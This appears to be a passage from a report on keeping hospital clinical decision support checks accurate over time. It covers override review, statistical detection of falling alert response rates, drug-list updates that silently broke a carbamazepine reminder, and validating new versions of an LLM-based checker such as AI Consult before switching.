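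Someone also has to check whether the alerts are still right. Each month, a pharmacist and a doctor could review a random sample of overrides, some alerts that clinicians followed, and some orders that the check passed. If the share of overrides they judge appropriate rises, say from 60% to 85%, the alerts have probably become worse.

Response rates can fall even if the alerts are as good as ever, as happened with the alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial. A hospital has to distinguish such a decline from chance variation. If clinicians usually respond to half of 400 alerts a month, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a monthly rate below 42.5% is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers would then have to read charts to see whether clinicians were ignoring good advice, as the proposed measure of alert fatigue requires.

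#### New drugs and new models

Updates to the drug database need their own check. At one medical centre, a rule reminded doctors to measure blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When the centre added a new brand, Equetro, to its drug list, nobody added it to the rule, so doctors received no reminders for patients who took it. An analyst noticed only because prescriptions for an older brand had suddenly dropped. Rules can also fail because of how a patient takes a drug. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine such failures, some with false alerts and others with missing ones. The rules often failed because they included routes by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream.

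A new version of a language-model checker can change its verdict on any order. Agweyu and colleagues kept AI Consult's instructions fixed and used a setting that makes the model's answers less variable, but they still describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. It is also unclear which version they tested, because they report using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o but the trial began in April. Either the date is a mistake or some officers used more than one version.

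Before switching to a new version, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent orders. If they disagree on 300, pharmacists can review those closely, but they also need to sample the rest for mistakes that both versions make. A proposed trial design similarly reuses an earlier trial's results for patients on whom the old and new models agree, and recruits new patients mainly where the models disagree. Reusing results works only if clinicians would have made the same decisions for those patients with either model. Two versions of AI Consult could both show red for the same patient but recommend different drugs, so researchers would have to compare the advice as well as the colour.
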